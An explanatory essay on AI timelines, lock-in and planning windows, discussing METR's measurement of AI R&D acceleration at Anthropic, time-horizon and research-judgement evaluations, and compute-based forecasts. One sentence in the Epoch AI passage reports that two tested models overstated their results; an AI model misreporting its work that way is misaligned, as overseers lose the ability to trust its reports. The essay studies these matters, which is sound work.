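# Planning for transformative AI on short and long timelines

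## What is being timed and what the two scenarios assume

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and informed estimates differ by decades. Governments, charities, companies and researchers who want to influence the outcome must still choose what to work on, and the right choice depends partly on how much time they have. The lock-in scenario assumes that the main consequences of AI become very hard to reverse within 5 to 15 years. The adjustment scenario assumes that laws, habits and values adapt to AI over 20 to 50 years and remain open to change throughout.

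Suppose a charitable funder has money for one grant in December 2026. One applicant wants a year's support to build better tools for catching AI systems that misbehave. Another wants to recruit and train students who it hopes will hold senior posts in governments and AI companies by the end of 2041. The funder thinks the training programme would do five times as much good, but only if its graduates reach those posts while they can still influence decisions about AI. The programme is therefore the better grant if the chance of that happening is above one in five. To estimate that chance, the funder needs to know when transformative AI is likely to arrive, but experts who give dates are often answering different questions.

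Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, did a similar calculation for a book in *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. A book needs about five years to have a real effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book project keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he said a five-year project might lose as much as half. A fifteen-year programme fares worse, because Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, three years before the students would be ready. Whether that makes them too late depends on what exactly happens in 2038.

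### The milestones

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is the most familiar term and the most loosely defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses it for systems that can match or beat people at most paid work across many fields. The report also gives seven other definitions.

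Surveys of AI researchers tend to use the term *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which has had two definitions. In an older survey, it meant machines that match or beat an average person in most professions. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, it meant unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast for HLMI in the 2023 survey was 2047. The median forecast for full automation of every occupation in the same survey was 2116, 69 years later, even though a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job.

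*Transformative AI* is defined by its effects. Forecasters often replace the comparison with the Industrial Revolution with something more measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ord's threshold is AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned, that is, if it pursued goals its makers did not intend. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* objected that people will argue for years over whether AI has become able to take over, just as they have argued over AGI. Ord agreed that the threshold is vague but saw no precise alternative that would work. With a checkable milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, forecasters have to estimate how hard the last 1% of those jobs are, and they still have to work out how that date relates to the one they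 care about. Accepting a vague threshold seems right for a planner some years away from it, though it will look worse as the threshold gets close.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast more or less dropped the word AGI in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) in favour of narrower milestones, two of which matter most here. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a company has a *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR) when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Such a system might be no use for running a hospital, whereas a *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) would be useful for at least the cognitive part of that work, because it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The *takeoff* is the period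 of rapid capability growth after AI takes over much of AI research. It may take a company from SAR to TED-AI in months or in years, or only with a great deal more computing power.

### From a working system to a changed society

Two people who agree on a milestone can still be timing different things about it. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

1. A capability exists, probably only inside the company that developed it, and perhaps in a form that no laboratory test can establish for certain.
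2. Firms and agencies deploy it, building it into products and routines.
3. Society begins to transform, in the sense that AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast when it will transform the economy. So a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labour impact until 2045" can both be right. In 2030, a laboratory could have a system that does an accountant's work as well as an accountant does. For some years afterwards, the system might cost too much to run, regulators might require a human signature, and firms might keep their staff while they worked out which jobs to reorganise. With these delays, employment statistics would not start to change until the 2040s.

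How long the gaps last is an open question. Sarma and colleagues mention the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption. They warn against applying that figure to AI, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. In the July interview, Ord gives a reason to still expect some delay, comparing a newly built superintelligence (an AI far beyond the best humans) to an exceptionally bright university graduate. The graduate has more raw ability than anyone in the firm but lacks the experience, relationships and trust that a senior post requires. Ord estimates that closing that gap could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

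Which stage to watch depends on the risk. A ministry that plans retraining can wait for labour statistics to change and still have time to respond, but an agency concerned with cyberattacks can't wait that long, because a dangerous capability can be used to cause harm long before most firms have adopted AI.

### Lock-in and the window

The funder's deadline need not coincide with any of RAND's stages. Graduates who start work after transformative AI arrives can still do some good if important matters are still undecided. They would be too late under *lock-in*, a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power have become very hard to change for a very long time.

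Writers define lock-in differently. *What is lock-in*, a comparison of definitions on the forum LessWrong, includes one from Stafforini and Vandermerwe (2023) that covers any property of the world that will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel requires a world order with AGI as its single highest decision-maker and with values that do not change. A border that nobody will ever be able to move would meet the first definition but not Riedel's. The economist Robin Hanson complains in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that the phrase "value lock-in" mixes up two processes. An immortal power might take over and forbid change, or competition among many parties might settle on whichever values survive best, with nobody in charge.

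Lock-in can also be partial. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. On that view, some very good and very bad futures would no longer be possible, but many others would. Giving a single year for lock-in is therefore a simplification. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post on recent forecasts, accepts that people would gradually lose the ability to change course, but still finds it useful to speak of a point of no return.

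With that simplification, the time left in which people can still shape the outcome, the *window*, is a sum:

**window = years until the capability exists + lock-in delay**

The *lock-in delay* is the time from the arrival of the capability until its consequences become very hard to reverse. If TED-AI arrives at the end of 2030 and lock-in follows 6 years later, the window is 10 years and closes in 2036. If lock-in instead follows 26 years later, the window is 30 years and closes in 2056. The window can therefore be long even if TED-AI arrives soon.

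The date and the delay have to refer to the same capability. Someone who counts from SAR needs a longer delay than someone who counts from TED-AI, because it must include the takeoff between the two. A planner who adds one forecaster's date for SAR to another's estimate of the delay after TED-AI omits the takeoff and gets a window that is too short.

People can also change the terms. The AI Futures Project states in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its forecasts assume progress as fast as technically feasible. If companies or governments agreed to slow down, the first term would be longer, perhaps by a lot, but that would not prove the forecasts wrong.

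### The two scenarios in calendar years

Counted from December 2026, the window in the lock-in scenario closes between roughly 2031 and 2041, and adaptation in the adjustment scenario runs until sometime between 2046 and 2076. These ranges are planning assumptions rather than estimates derived from data, and they have visible flaws.

The ranges leave out the years from 15 to 20. If AI arrives in 2042 and its consequences become fixed within a year, the window closes in that gap. The ranges also start later than some forecasts. Lifland and colleagues now expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and Mowshowitz calls it unlikely but realistic that humanity passes the point of no return that same year. A one-year window is a fifth as long as the shortest one in the lock-in scenario. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it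 assumes the crucial events will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

The scenarios would differ even if AI arrived in the same year in both. The lock-in scenario limits how long people can still change things, while the adjustment scenario describes how long they need to adapt. The adjustment scenario also assumes that nothing will stop them partway. Someone who finds it more believable may not dispute any forecast of what AI will be able to do. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of these debates, goes further and treats the dispute over whether AGI will transform society as mainly a philosophical one about how technological change works, and only secondarily about the technology. That description fits the argument over the lock-in delay rather well, but it fits the argument over arrival dates less well because measurements of AI systems do bear on those dates.

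### Four combinations

The timing of AI's arrival and the timing of social change can vary separately. Social change here means *diffusion* (the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions) and the adjustments people make around it.

When most people hear of short timelines, they picture AI capabilities arriving early and society changing fast. Plans for this scenario have to work with the world as it is now. Ord notes that if transformative AI came in 2028, the United States would probably have the same president, and the leading companies and main technologies would be much the same.

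If capability comes early and social change is slow, both forecasts in RAND's example come true. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) argues briefly for this combination, on the grounds that nobody would deploy AGI everywhere at once and that AGI would not immediately remove the limits imposed by infrastructure and supply chains. Slow change is reassuring about jobs but much less so about power. A company or government that holds the capability can use it for its own ends without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it, so lock-in could still happen early.

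If transformative AI arrives late but society then changes quickly, people will have a long time to prepare but little time to react. They will also be preparing for a world unlike today's. By 2035, Ord suggests, a burst bubble may have wiped out today's leading AI companies, China may have pulled ahead in chips, and double-digit unemployment may have built public support for regulation that no politician would propose now. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, has raised the possibility that a late takeoff would be extremely fast because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. After a long and fairly quiet wait, people could then have only a year or two to react.

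With late capability and slow social change, the adjustment scenario holds in its purest form, and the funder should back the students.

### A half-finished adjustment

Planning is hardest if lock-in comes while culture is still adjusting to AI. Suppose lock-in comes after 10 years and cultural adjustment takes 30. At a steady pace, society would be a third of the way through adjusting at lock-in, or less if adjustment started slowly. Lock-in would then preserve whatever was in force in 2036, which might not resemble either the world before AI or the settlement people would eventually have reached.

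In 2036, the law on who may own and direct millions of AI workers might consist of company statutes written for firms with human staff, a few emergency decrees, and some cases still under appeal. With another twenty years, voters and courts might throw most of that out. People usually put up with bad early rules for a new technology because they expect to revise them, but here that expectation would be wrong.

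The arrival date matters little in this example. The problem is the gap between the time left before lock-in and the time the adjustment takes. A planner can narrow that gap by postponing lock-in or by bringing forward the parts of the adjustment that would be worst to leave undone.

### Reading a forecast

Nobody knows either term of the sum, so a careful forecast spreads probability over many years. The *mode* is the single most likely year. The *median* is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The *80% interval* runs from the date by which that chance is 10% to the date by which it is 90%, so the forecaster sees a one-in-five chance that the event falls outside it.

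For AI milestones these numbers lie far apart. The event cannot happen before today but could be decades away, so the curve rises steeply and then has a long tail. Kokotajlo's curve for TED-AI from early 2026, as Ord reports it, peaks in 2028, though Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would exist by then. The median was in 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divided the curve by American presidential terms, giving 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. Ord describes these as chances of transformative AI, although the curve is for TED-AI. A planner who considered only the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

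Confusing the mode with the median has already misled newspaper readers. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists press reports that compared the group's earlier most likely year with a median from its newer work. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

Adding two medians is also an unreliable way to estimate the window when the curves are skewed. Suppose the years until the capability and the lock-in delay are independent, and each follows a long-tailed exponential curve with a median of 4 years. The median window is then about 9.7 years rather than 8, because a long wait in either one makes the total long.

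The funder can use Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve to estimate the chance that the students will be ready in time. If the deadline is the arrival of TED-AI itself, students who are ready in December 2041 are in time only if TED-AI arrives after that date, which has a chance of between 10% and 24% on the curve. If lock-in instead follows ten years after TED-AI, they are in time if TED-AI arrives after December 2031, and the chance rises to between 37% and 50%. Since the required chance was one in five, a ten-year delay settles the choice in favour of the students, but the choice is close if there is no delay.

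The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the curve, moving Kokotajlo and colleagues' TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. If TED-AI arrived at the end of 2027, the training programme would be in time only if the lock-in delay were at least fourteen years.

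## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Forecasts that put superhuman AI as early as 2027 depend heavily on whether AI already speeds up its own development. Suppose a company would need six more years to reach TED-AI at its old pace. If AI doubles the pace and nothing else changes, the company needs three years. If the pace keeps rising as the AI improves, it needs less. The speedup would also shorten the takeoff. Measuring this speedup is more directly relevant to the lock-in scenario than any other measurement. It matters much less to the adjustment scenario, in which courts, schools and voters limit the speed of change.

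AI can speed up researchers' own work more than it speeds up progress in the models they build. An engineer who writes code ten times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish, and when researchers get more done, most of their extra ideas may fail. So a twelvefold gain in how fast people work and a twofold gain in how fast models improve can both be real at the same company in the same month.

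### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the pace of improvement comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but METR did not request or get access to those models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

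METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Press reports tended to omit the restriction to such tasks. For example, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

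| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised the team) |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark index, models from all developers | 1.4 |

The index is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmark results into one score. A single benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right, but an index can keep rising as long as some of its benchmarks are still hard. METR acknowledges that Anthropic is running short of hard benchmarks. Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier pace, making in one year roughly the progress that would previously have taken two.

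The confidence interval lies well above 1, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it doesn't account for the choice of which models to include. It also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. That assumption matters because an index has no natural unit, so ten points near the top of the scale need not represent as much progress as ten points near the bottom. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

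It is also unsettled whether the line became steeper or simply jumped. Anthropic's Mythos models, a larger family that first appeared in the spring of 2026, scored far above their predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. A single jump would be of little use in forecasting next year's progress. However, adding the recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which counts against a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also fit quite well. If that fit is right, progress has sped up, but the steady part of the speed-up is smaller than the headline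 figure.

METR has two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's scores before late 2025 may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The 1.4 figure is more relevant for estimating the pace of the whole industry, while the leading company's pace matters more for estimating when the first company will reach a milestone, provided that its acceleration is real.

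METR also used evidence beyond the index, but hardly anyone outside can examine it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the purpose was to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that member's work. It also conceded that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

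How much these limits matter depends on how far one trusts METR's judgement. From the published benchmark data alone, a reader could reasonably believe in anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling. The case for a figure close to 2 relies on people who saw further evidence that they can't share.

An earlier episode suggests that the redacted material is not obviously more reassuring. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a warning threshold if AI automation is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic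 that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

A company can also speed up by hiring people, buying chips or having a lucky year, but none of these would reinforce itself as automation might. METR guesses that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but considers this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In late 2025, other factors probably played a large part. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up, and staff did not agree on AI's share.

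Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% is too high because Anthropic also uses computing power to test ideas before any large training run. This *R&D compute* is different from the training compute that METR ruled out. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which

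**software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45**

In this model, if R&D compute stays fixed, research labour must rise about 3.5-fold to double the pace of software progress. If R&D compute doubles, labour only needs to double too, and compute accounts for 45% of the acceleration. Allowing for such an increase in compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

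A forecaster needs to separate the effect of AI from the effect of extra computing power, even if the computing power was worth buying only because AI had made the researchers faster. A company that has the chips can run more copies of an AI researcher at short notice, but new chips need factories, power and money. If a large part of the acceleration comes from R&D compute, it will slow down when the supply of chips does. Tadepalli adds that this would make restrictions on R&D compute a more effective kind of regulation.

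### Why the staff's own figures are so much higher

In October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal emoji polls on the company's Slack how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work. The average was about twelve times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. One researcher felt faster because people used to skip some experiments when each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they now try far more of them. But an experiment that takes only an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and it may still fail.

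METR had already criticised a more formal survey. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. It also cited its own research showing that answers to such surveys tend to be badly calibrated.

METR's 2025 trial with software developers shows how inaccurate self-reported speedups can be. Sixteen experienced open-source programmers brought 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Unfamiliar tools may explain some of the slowdown. According to notes by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, on a 2025 discussion of the trial, productivity at Meta followed a J-shaped curve, in which people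 lost time while learning a tool before they began to save any.

The slowdown result is out of date because the tools have changed so much. When METR repeated the experiment, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. By then, many participants were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed the work on which AI helped most. This kind of experiment gets harder to run as AI gets more useful, and people's impressions are a poor substitute for it.

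Counting output avoids the problem of faulty impressions but ignores quality. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity for that reason. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what an eightfold increase would imply if the code were as good and as concise as before. Under every standard economic model Kwa tried, coding agents alone would make researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

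Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses "productive" in a strict sense, which it calls *serial labour acceleration*. A company has a fourfold acceleration if it would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, without AI and without getting tired. The extra hours would speed up everything, including meetings and thinking. In April 2026, Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached a factor of 4.

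OpenAI reports that in September its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. This figure is even easier to misread, because it measures how long the agents run, not what they discover (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). An agent that spends a night on a dead end still adds to the count.

### Time horizons

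All these figures describe people working with AI. METR's *time horizon* describes AI working alone. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR measures it as follows:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, without AI, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI agent tries the same tasks without human help.
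3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.

The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)**

When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success rate of 50%. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the formula gives 80%, and it is always shorter than *h*.

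In February 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 1 hour and 3 minutes. These horizons measure how long the tasks take people, and the agent may finish much sooner. The gap between them is wide because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The two points imply a success rate of about 66% on tasks that take people four hours. A manager who needs work to be right four times in five could therefore delegate only tasks that take a person up to about an hour.

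In March 2023, GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. Growth from 4 minutes to 14.5 hours in just under three years means a doubling about every four and a half months. METR originally estimated one doubling every seven months and saw signs of faster growth in 2024, but from only six data points. It then revised the task set, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. The essay *METR Time Horizons* uses the revised data to derive growth of about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It attributes some of that pace to a rapid rise in spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

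The choice of doubling time soon makes a large difference. Starting from 14.5 hours in February, the seven-month rate gives a horizon of roughly 40 hours in December 2026, and the tenfold rate gives roughly 100. To find out which is closer, METR would need many tasks that take a skilled person one to three working weeks, and it would have to pay people to do them. With only a few such tasks, one extra success or failure can change the estimate a lot. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Time horizons are good evidence that AI has improved enormously since 2023, but much weaker evidence on whether the pace changed in the past few months, which is what a forecaster most wants to know.

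### Strong on graded tasks, weak on open questions

Time-horizon tasks mostly involve reaching a goal that someone else has set. Research also involves deciding which goals are worth pursuing and whether to believe a finding, and tests of these skills have given conflicting results.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents finished, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved watching over training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. These figures come from everyday work, and researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate can therefore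 rise because the agents have improved or because people have learned what to give them, and it can fall if people become more ambitious.

Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Running time is about as clear a goal as research offers, and an agent can test a change and keep or discard it within minutes.

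In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure something closer to scientific judgement. They gave models eight new, open-ended problems of the kind that AI companies work on. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent carried them out. Every model used the same agent, which kept coding skill from affecting the scores. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing time on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

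Models were scored by efficiency, so a researcher who reaches the expert's score with half the experimental computing power counts as twice as good. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as good as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

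However, progress in the same experiment shows no break in trend when measured by the models' final scores, and has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Efficiency and final score can diverge when extra experiments bring diminishing gains. For example, if an expert needs 20 hours of computing to raise a score from 70 to 72, a model that does it in 5 hours is four times as efficient, even if it never gets past 73. Efficiency is arguably the right measure for predicting how fast a company with limited chips will move, because wasting fewer experiments is like having more computing power. The final score seems more relevant to predicting whether AI will find things that people would have missed.

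TasteVal also gives the model its problem, and models have done much worse when they had to decide more for themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are little evidence of an ability to invent one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human authors had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the human authors rejected both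 of the resulting studies.

Models also have trouble telling good ideas from bad ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. It estimated that human researchers would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

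Epoch AI used one training method and Kirgis and colleagues used two questions, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern is plausible. AI does best where a computer can score the work quickly and the agent can correct itself, and worst where an experienced person has to judge whether the work was worth doing. This fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life."

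A company can double its pace of research without autonomous AI. If people choose the questions and AI does nearly everything else, research can go much faster even while AI does poorly on tests of open-ended research. To have a Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would have to trust AI to choose the questions too. The twofold acceleration is therefore strong evidence about the next year or so of human-led research, but weaker evidence about when people will stop being needed. The poor test results may also be out of date, because Epoch AI tested models that have since been superseded, and AI can improve a great deal in six months.

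### Whether the acceleration compounds

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment, drew the most dramatic conclusion from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of 2 if it is doubling the overall pace of progress. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Training compute has not sped up, so better methods must supply all of the extra progress. If they used to supply half the total, they must now come three times as fast to double it. If they supplied two-thirds, they must come 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
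2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers get faster, their speed has to rise by the square of the gain, which gives a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Good ideas get harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. To hold the new pace for several months, the boost to researchers has to keep growing. Cotra's rough figure for today is 10.

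Cotra notes that a factor of 10 is close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic's staff reported in their Slack polls. The agreement is suggestive at best, because Cotra's figure could easily be several times higher or lower and the polls, for the reasons already given, are weak evidence.

The last step is compounding, in which better AI speeds up researchers further and they then build better AI sooner. Cotra's headline is that a naive extrapolation of this implies superintelligence within a year. A simplified calculation shows how the time could be so short. Suppose a year's worth of old-style progress now takes six months, and each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before. The waits are then 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never reaches 12 months. If each instead takes only 10% less time than the one before, the company makes just over two years'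 worth of progress in 12 months, barely more than it would at a constant doubled pace. The present pace is the same in both cases, so the dramatic conclusion depends on how quickly the waits shrink, which a single year of noisy data can't establish.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, regards the assessment as clear evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. That acceleration requires a feedback loop in which more capable AI adds a lot of research labour, the added labour increases the total research effort, and the added effort makes the AI more capable again. Recent events have made Davidson much more confident about the first of these links and only slightly more confident about the last.

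The middle link is the main point of dispute. More labour helps little if every idea has to wait for scarce computing power. Some economists expect this bottleneck to limit progress severely and early, so that progress can grow no faster than the scarcer input. Davidson believes the Anthropic data rule out this view, because the company roughly doubled its pace through extra labour while the growth of its computing power did not accelerate. But if Tadepalli is right that R&D compute rose along with AI labour, the data don't test this view. Data on how Anthropic's R&D compute grew would help settle the disagreement more than another survey of its engineers.

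Even if labour has been enough so far, computing power could become the limit later. Davidson has always found that version of the bottleneck view the most plausible, and nothing in the assessment excludes it. Some improvements may also appear only when researchers train much larger models, in which case better software could not substitute for new data centres. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for obstacles and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an early stall, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly METR was able to investigate them.

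Cotra's third step also counts against the headline. If ideas get harder to find, part of every gain in research speed is used up by the added difficulty. Progress compounds only if AI improves researchers' output faster than the remaining problems get harder. So far the gains have been largest on tasks that a computer can grade. As those tasks come to take almost no time, the work that AI does badly will take up more of the total. If choosing questions and judging results takes a tenth of a project and doesn't speed up, the whole project can never run more than ten times as fast. An AI that learned to choose questions and judge results well would remove that limit, so the weak results on open-ended research deserve as much attention as the twofold acceleration.

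A planner can take the lock-in scenario seriously without accepting the extrapolation. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even without a runaway process. At that pace, six years of remaining work would take two to three years.

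## Models that turn trends into arrival dates

Even if AI research is known to have sped up, predicting an arrival date also requires an estimate of how much research remains. Forecasters model this by choosing a quantity that has grown steadily, guessing the level a milestone requires, and calculating when the trend will reach that level. The growth rate is usually the best-measured part of the model, while the required level is mostly guesswork because nobody has yet built the system. The past growth rate also becomes less applicable as AI contributes more to its own development.

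### Two models built on computing power

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report Biological Anchors put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. According to the newsletter Future Matters, its model has three parts: the computing power needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement, and the growth of training runs as chips get cheaper and investors spend more. Cotra based the requirement on estimates of how much computation a human brain does, hence the report's name. In the model, transformative AI arrives when the largest training run that anyone will pay for meets the falling requirement.

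Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective, finds that Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing, and so more or less foresaw the recent boom in data centres. Cotra's big error was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, after doing, by the report's own account, "very little research" on the subject. The actual gain was about 200% a year, a tripling. Over ten years, a 30% annual gain cuts the computing power needed about 14-fold, while an annual tripling cuts it about 59,000-fold. If training compute also grows 3.6-fold a year, the recent rate, closing a millionfold gap between what companies have and what they need takes about nine years on Cotra's assumption and about six at the actual rate.

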